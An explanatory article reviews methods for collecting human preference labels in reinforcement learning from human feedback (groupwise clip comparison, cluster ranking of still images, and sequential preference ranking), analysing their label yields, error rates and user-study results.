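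Suggestions come from a score that Kompatscher and colleagues adapted from the usual rule for picking pairs:

score = B / (r × W)

B is how much several reward models disagree about pairs with one clip from each group, W is how much they disagree about pairs within a group, and r is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's. The program therefore favours groups that are uniform inside, similar in size and hard for the models to rank against each other.

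One comparison between a group of m clips and a group of n clips produces max(m, n) labels. The program draws pairs with one clip from each group, so that every clip appears at least once, and labels each pair as if the rater had compared those two clips. Groups of six and four clips give six labels, although 24 pairs are possible. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all possible pairs, agents often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

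Comparing two groups of equal size yields one label for every two clips, the same as comparing pairs, so any time saved must come from the rater watching several clips at once and making a single decision. Unequal groups yield more labels per clip, but the clips in the smaller group appear in several labels.

### Ten experts with 21 minutes per tool

Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning tried both this tool and a standard one for comparing pairs. After 30 minutes of training, they taught Hopper to move to the right, judging by the same criteria as the 2017 contractors. They gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each tool, and half of them used the group tool first. With the group tool, they were asked to follow the program's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

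| Average per participant | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in 21 minutes | 203.9 | 380.7 |
| Seconds per label | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Labels that contradict the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Final return of the agent | 648 | 1,043 |

The group tool produced 86.7% more labels, and nine of the ten participants gave more with it. The other participant gave 226 with the group tool and 235 with pairs, while the participant with the largest increase went from 202 to 584. Calculated from the individual counts, the 95% confidence interval for the average increase is about 89 to 265 labels per session. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a master's thesis on the same approach, reports a smaller increase of 71.2% in its abstract.

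The time per judgement is also about 6.2 seconds for pairs. It is unknown for groups, because Kompatscher and colleagues report the number of labels but not the number of group judgements. Including the time spent exploring the tree, each group judgement took about ten seconds if it gave three labels, or about 26 seconds if it gave eight.

The 86.7% saving is relative to a fairly slow baseline. Contractors in the 2017 study averaged about 3.3 seconds per comparison on Atari clips, so they produced labels from pairs as quickly as these experts did from groups. The two studies used different tasks, screens and raters, but the saving still isn't evidence that comparing groups is faster than the fastest work with pairs.

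Agents trained with the group tool did better in seven of ten cases. If the tools were equally good, seven or more wins would happen about 17% of the time, and Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. More labels didn't reliably produce a better agent. The participant who trained the best agent gave 348 group labels, fewer than average. Some others gave more labels with groups than with pairs but ended up with a worse agent.

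Participants rated the group tool as more efficient and useful than comparing pairs, but harder to use. The participant whose agent performed best also found it more mentally demanding. All ten participants knew reinforcement learning well, so crowd workers might need more training or benefit less.

Kompatscher and colleagues also used the tool themselves to teach behaviours without a written reward function. Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 labels given in 34 minutes, or 2.0 seconds per label. The single backflip taught in 2017 took 900 comparisons and just under an hour. Teaching a two-legged robot to do the splits took 3.9 seconds per label, and teaching Half-Cheetah to stand up took 3.5.

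### Labels that share one judgement

The loss function treats every label as separate evidence, but the labels from one group judgement tend to be right or wrong together. If a rater prefers the wrong group of six, most or all of the six labels will be wrong, whereas a mistake in one of six separate comparisons would make only one label wrong.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If each judgement gives k labels and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating averages

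effective number of labels = number of labels / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With 381 labels and k = 3, the effective number of labels is 381 if the errors are unrelated and 127 if they always occur together. At a correlation of 0.43, it equals the 204 labels that participants gave when comparing pairs. The formula accounts only for errors, so group labels may still help by covering more of the agent's behaviour.

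Shared errors also make the difference in error rates less certain. If all 5,846 labels were independent, the difference between 12.8% for pairs and 10.8% for groups would have a p-value of about 0.03. Counting every three group labels as one answer raises the p-value to about 0.08. Neither calculation allows for differences between the ten participants. The average participant gave about 41 wrong labels and 340 correct ones with groups, compared with about 26 wrong and 178 correct with pairs.

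Groups can still lower the error rate, because errors in judging individual clips partly cancel out. Suppose two groups of four clips differ by 1 in average reward, and the rater's impression of each clip has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares judging pairs from these groups one at a time with judging the groups by their averages. The spread is the standard deviation of the true rewards within each group.

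| Spread within each group | Wrong labels from single pairs | Wrong labels from groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% |
| 1 | 21% | 28% |

Uniform groups cut the errors by two-thirds. With a spread of 1, even a correct group judgement produces many wrong labels, because some clips in the worse group are better than some in the better group. Removing outliers before choosing and clustering the clips well should therefore both improve the labels. In ten test runs, the tree's groups were more uniform in true reward than groups formed from two kinds of scatter plot.

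The calculation assumes that the rater misjudges each clip independently, so it doesn't cover misunderstandings of the task. Participants in the user study chose about a third of the group comparisons themselves and may have picked easy ones, which could also explain the lower error rate. Nobody judged the same clips both in pairs and in groups.

### The 69.34% gain in simulation

The paper's most prominent result, a 69.34% gain in return, comes from simulated raters. Kompatscher and colleagues tested three simulated raters on six tasks, with five runs per task and 400 comparisons per run. One rater compared pairs, one compared groups that the program suggested, and one searched for groups itself. The table shows average final returns on the true reward (higher is better).

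| Task | Pairs | Suggested groups | Self-chosen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| Half-Cheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| Mountain car | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| Grid world | 762 | 712 | 770 |

The gain from self-chosen groups ranges from about 1% on the last two tasks to more than sixfold for the walker. To combine the tasks, the researchers rescaled the returns by their interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. They report gains over pairs of 69.34% for self-chosen groups and 41.3% for suggested groups, and a gain of 28.04% for self-chosen groups over suggested ones. The 28.04% is the first figure minus the second. If these were ordinary percentage increases, it would be about 20%. The 69.34% is therefore probably a difference of 0.69 on the rescaled score, not a 69% increase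 in reward. The gain over pairs is statistically significant for self-chosen groups (p = 0.009) but not for suggested groups (p = 0.11).

The simulated rater that chose its own groups knew each group's true average return, which no person would know. It used this knowledge to spread its comparisons evenly from poor behaviour to good. It also skipped groups whose rewards overlapped heavily, which removed many of the cases where group labels are wrong. The result shows what very skilled exploration could achieve, and real raters will probably do worse.

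The 400 comparisons produced 400 labels from pairs, 690 from self-chosen groups and 1,209 from suggested groups, so Kompatscher and colleagues repeated the test with the same number of labels for all three raters. Self-chosen groups scored 0.920 on the rescaled measure and pairs scored 0.582. This difference was about half as large as before and no longer significant (p = 0.078). Suggested groups scored −0.003, significantly worse than pairs (p = 0.035). On average, a label from suggested groups was therefore less useful than one from pairs, as one would expect if labels from the same judgement partly repeat each other.

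Comparing groups and pairs at equal numbers of labels is hard on groups because it ignores their main advantage, which is speed. Using equal numbers of judgements instead favours groups too much, since a group takes longer to judge than a pair. For self-chosen groups, the original simulation happens to come close to a comparison at equal human time. It gave them 1.7 times as many labels as pairs, and the experts produced 1.9 times as many with groups as with pairs in the same 21 minutes.

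### Ranking clusters of still images

An earlier tool, described in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022), produced more labels from each judgement. It showed the rater a scatter plot of 2,000 moments from the agent's behaviour, with similar moments close together. Hovering over a point displayed a still image. The rater drew loops around several clusters and ranked them from worst to best, and the tool turned every pair of images from different clusters into a label. Five clusters of 20 images each would give 4,000 labels, because there are ten pairs of clusters with 400 image pairs each.

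Zhang and colleagues compared the human time needed for cluster ranking with the time needed to compare pairs of single images. On a task with the Reacher arm, cluster ranking took 1,330 seconds to reach the best result that image pairs achieved in 3,345. Teaching the Cheetah robot to stand on its head took 1,800 seconds with cluster ranking and 12,489 with image pairs. Image pairs therefore took about 2.5 and 7 times as long, but most of the work behind these figures was simulated.

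For the image pairs, Zhang and colleagues assumed 3 seconds per comparison, the lower end of the range that contractors needed for video clips in 2017. For the clusters, one person timed a few rounds of ranking, and the researchers used the average. At 3 seconds each, the Reacher baseline works out to 1,115 comparisons. If people could compare two still images in 1.2 seconds, clusters would lose their advantage on that task. On the Cheetah task, people would have to compare them in 0.4 seconds, so the saving there depends less on the 3-second assumption.

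A person ranked clusters for Reacher and for a swimming robot, in three runs per task, and the results were about as good as the simulated ones or better. Nobody ranked clusters for the Cheetah task, or compared pairs of images for any of the three tasks. The tasks required only a pose, which a single image can show. Ranking clusters of still images doesn't work for most of the behaviour that raters judge in clips, because a still can't show movement, such as whether Hopper is rising or falling.

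### Reusing clips the rater has already seen

Raters can also keep comparing pairs while the program infers further labels from their answers. If clip A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C, so nobody needs to compare A with C. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes SeqRank, a method that arranges the comparisons to make such inferences common. The rater compares each new clip with one they have already seen, either the most recent clip or the best one so far. A hundred answers then require 101 clips instead of 200.

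Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with ten clips whose rewards, in order of appearance, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Both versions take nine answers. Comparing each clip with the previous one gives 15 labels, including inferred ones. For example, the falling run 8, 6, 4, 3 gives six labels from three answers. Comparing each clip with the best so far gives 26 labels.

This order is a favourable one. With clips in random order, comparing M clips with the best so far gives on average

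2 × (M − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M))

labels. For ten clips that is about 14, or 1.6 per answer, and the ratio approaches 2 in long sequences. Comparing with the previous clip approaches 1.39 labels per answer.

These averages assume that raters never call a tie or contradict themselves. A mistake can also lead the program to infer other wrong labels. In the example, if the rater wrongly prefers the clip worth 6 to the one worth 8, and then correctly prefers the clip worth 7 to the one worth 6, the program wrongly concludes that 7 beats 8. Hwang and colleagues account for the dependence between labels in their proofs, but not for this kind of error.

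Comparing with the best clip so far has another drawback. In a random sequence, the twentieth clip has only a 5% chance of being the best yet, so raters nearly always answer that the old clip is better. That answer is easy to give but conveys less than 0.3 bits.

In simulations with equal numbers of answers, comparing each clip with the best so far improved returns on movement tasks by 29.0% on average and success rates on robot-arm tasks by 25.0%. Comparing each clip with the previous one improved returns by 10.3% and success rates by 1.2%. A synthetic labeller gave these answers without errors, which favours a method that builds on earlier answers.

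Hwang and colleagues also had 35 people teach Cheetah to run. Five trained an agent from scratch with 200 answers, and the other 30 gave 20 answers each to improve an agent already trained on synthetic labels. Agents trained from scratch did 47.7% better than with ordinary pairs when people compared each clip with the best so far, and 38.6% better when they compared it with the previous one. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 2.20 for ordinary pairs, 3.00 for comparisons with the previous clip and 3.93 for comparisons with the best. Participants said it was convenient to have their favourite clip as the reference.

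The paper counts labels per answer but doesn't report how long each answer took. A rater who remembers the reference clip has only one new clip to watch, so each answer may well be faster, much as people rate single clips faster than they compare pairs. But a rater who has to rewatch the reference clip every time would save little time, so the extra labels would come only from the inferences.
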